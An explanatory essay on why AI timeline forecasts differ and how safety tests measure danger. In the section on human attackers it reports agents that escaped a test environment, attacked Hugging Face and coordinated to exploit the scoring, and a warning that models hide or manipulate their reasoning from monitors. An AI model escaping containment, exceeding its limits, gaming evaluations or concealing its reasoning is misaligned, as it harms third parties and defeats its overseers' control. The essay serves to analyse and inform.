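The gap has appeared in every survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that participants in the first put full automation 122 years away. The latest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its results. The table shows the year by which each survey's participants collectively saw a 50% chance.

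| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may forget that the question is about what is possible. The earlier questions may also have made participants more cautious by leading them to think of a hard case. Before forecasting full automation, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

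The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Some participants named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, while others gave the chance for particular years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's forecasts and 34 years away in the second group's.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that people reported the earlier forecast, for tasks, far more widely than the later one, for occupations. Readers who see only 2042 don't learn that a similar question produced 2098. Adamczewski combined the two forecasts into a single estimate, which is reasonable if they describe the same event.

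The last few tasks strongly affect such dates. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to do various shares of all paid human tasks. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do 90% of these tasks in 25 years, and the same chance for 99% in 50 years.

People also find it hard to predict which tasks AI will master last. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, and to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one with a million-dollar prize, in 27. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 holds up, a mathematician working with an AI solved such a problem after three years. The comparison isn't exact, because a person took part, but AI doesn't yet seem close to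 wiring a house.

Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey replied, and Portfolio notes that those at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less. But poor sampling doesn't explain the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations, since both questions went to people from the same sample.

### Why one forecast has 2050 and another has 2027

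The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Its definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system must outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

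These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and both groups gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The forecasters were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it first exists. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, the institute corrected an earlier report that missed this distinction and treated the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario as the scenario's probability.

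The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects great changes much sooner. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November 2026 update, which according to its title is about how the intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 "after all". That is 23 years before the experts' median date for AGI.

The two groups are forecasting different events. One of the project's main milestones is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The engineers could still be better than the AI at some things. A company could reach this milestone long before its AI outperformed nearly every accountant and lawyer.

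The panel's answers to another question help show how much the choice of event matters. The experts expected that by 2030 a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the superforecasters expected this by 2028. These dates are only one to three years later than the project's date, although an intelligence explosion probably requires a model that can do more than eight-hour tasks. Most of the 23 years fall between that software milestone and AGI as the panel defines it.

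The panel's definition explains why it is forecasting a later event, but not why that event should come roughly 20 years later. If AI can greatly speed up its own development, it might go from writing software to doing every office job within a few years, and then the choice of definition would hardly affect the date. The panel's dates imply a much slower spread from one kind of work to the next. The two groups therefore disagree most about what happens after AI masters software, and neither can yet check its answer.

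The panel may be too cautious about near-term progress. In its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. METR measured one of just over three hours before the survey closed. AI Futures Project has also revised its forecast, and its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had.

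Forecasters can also appear to change their minds partly because they are forecasting a different event. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's past forecasts. In early 2020, his median for machines that match people was roughly 2050. That November, his median for a "point of no return", which could come before such machines, was 2030.

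It is fairer to compare forecasts that use the same definition. FutureSearch follows researchers who have published several forecasts with similar definitions, roughly that AI can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Differences between those forecasts mostly reflect views of progress. But a shared definition can still be a poor one. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus as too strict, because it includes robotics, which AI may not need in order to transform office work or science, and too loose, because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas.

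Companies' definitions are no clearer. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) notes that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all define AGI by comparison with people, without saying which people. According to leaked documents, Microsoft and OpenAI also had a definition that required OpenAI's systems to generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check, but a company could earn that much from a very popular product of modest ability.

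### Thresholds based on harm

Safety tests can avoid some of these problems by measuring what damage a model could do. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. A model can reach that level while still unable to do many ordinary jobs. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are similarly based on how much a model could help someone make or use such weapons.

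Human level would be a poor threshold for safety tests. It could come too late, because a model that is bad at planning errands may already be dangerously good at hacking. It could also come too early, because a model that matched an ordinary office worker in every way wouldn't know how to make a nerve agent.

But testers can't measure the harm directly, since they can't let a model attack a real power grid. They need a substitute, and it usually involves a comparison with people. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, which it estimates would take a skilled person 20 hours to complete.

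The exercise combines both kinds of measure. Whether the model takes over the network is an effect, regardless of whether a person would have done it the same way. The 20 hours are a comparison with people, which helps readers see what the model changes, because an attack that once took a specialist two and a half days may now require only a subscription. The hours don't measure harm, since 20 hours of work could shut down a hospital or a hobby website.

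Counting completed steps can also mislead us about the danger. Suppose a model needs to complete all 32 steps, has the same chance of success at each and can't retry. With a 90% chance per step, it would complete the attack about 3% of the time. With 95%, that rises to 19%, and with 99%, to 72%. A small improvement in skill can therefore turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the danger rises at a lower level of skill.

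The hours also don't measure scale, since a criminal could run a hundred copies of the model against a hundred networks. An effect-based test should therefore record how much each attempt costs and how much human help it needs.

### What a list of human attackers leaves out

Testers often decide what to look for by studying what human criminals and spies have done. This is a sensible start, because an AI agent can use the same stolen passwords and unpatched software. But a list of human methods could miss the way AI agents coordinate. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports their finding that about 1,200 agents exchanged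 more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and exploit the scoring.

Any list would have included breaking into a company, but probably not the number of attackers or their reason. A student might break into a school's computers to see how an exam is marked, but few security teams plan for 700 such students working together.

Human attackers manipulate people all the time, but Pachocki says the agents kept to a rule against doing so, even as they ignored other limits. A test that concentrated on fraudulent emails would therefore have given reassuring results.

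Some dangers from AI have no human equivalent. OpenAI checks what its models intend partly by reading the reasoning they write as they work. Pachocki warns that this is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any down. Police can't read a burglar's thoughts, so studying burglars would not suggest testing whether a model can hide its reasoning. To find such dangers, testers have to start from how the system works and what its developers rely on to control it.

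### When a missing skill holds everything up

Critics of this argument can reply that the human skills AI lacks may be the ones that matter. OpenAI's own figures give them some support. Kahn reports that in mid-August 2026 its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of the work researchers handed to agents, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

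The 3.1 workdays measure effort, so they don't mean that OpenAI's research goes three or four times as fast. If people have to choose each direction and rescue many of the longer tasks, that human work limits how much adding agents can speed up research (Amdahl's law). In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought that AGI would need a fundamental discovery, which also suggests that more of the same may not be enough.

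This is good evidence about research in 2026 but weak evidence about how long the bottleneck will last. It also doesn't show that human level is the right threshold. If planning is the bottleneck, forecasters should measure planning, and they can ignore many other things that people do better than AI. A bottleneck for one purpose may not matter for another, since a criminal can plan a break-in and have the model carry it out.

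Overall parity matters more for replacing labour. An employer can't dismiss everyone while part of the work still needs a person, and a government that wants to know when people could stop working altogether has to consider every occupation, including electricians. But large job losses could come before parity. If AI does 90% of the work in an office of ten and the remaining tasks are easy to combine, one person might be enough. Fletcher and Khan describe a proposal by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, that compares AI with people without requiring it to match them at everything. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it passed the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

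Someone who believes that AI is extremely capable can treat every success as proof and dismiss every failure by saying that AI is unlike us and doesn't need that ability. Pachocki's "enough" allows this because he doesn't say how many abilities are enough or which ones. It is also hard to test whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, because a company is unlikely to fire its engineers as a test.

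A forecast can avoid the problem by naming an effect, a date and a result that would count against it. For example, someone might predict that by the end of 2027 a model will complete the 32-step attack nine times out of ten without help. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 has a date, but Kahn describes the system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Unless OpenAI says how much less, it will be hard to tell whether it has met the goal.
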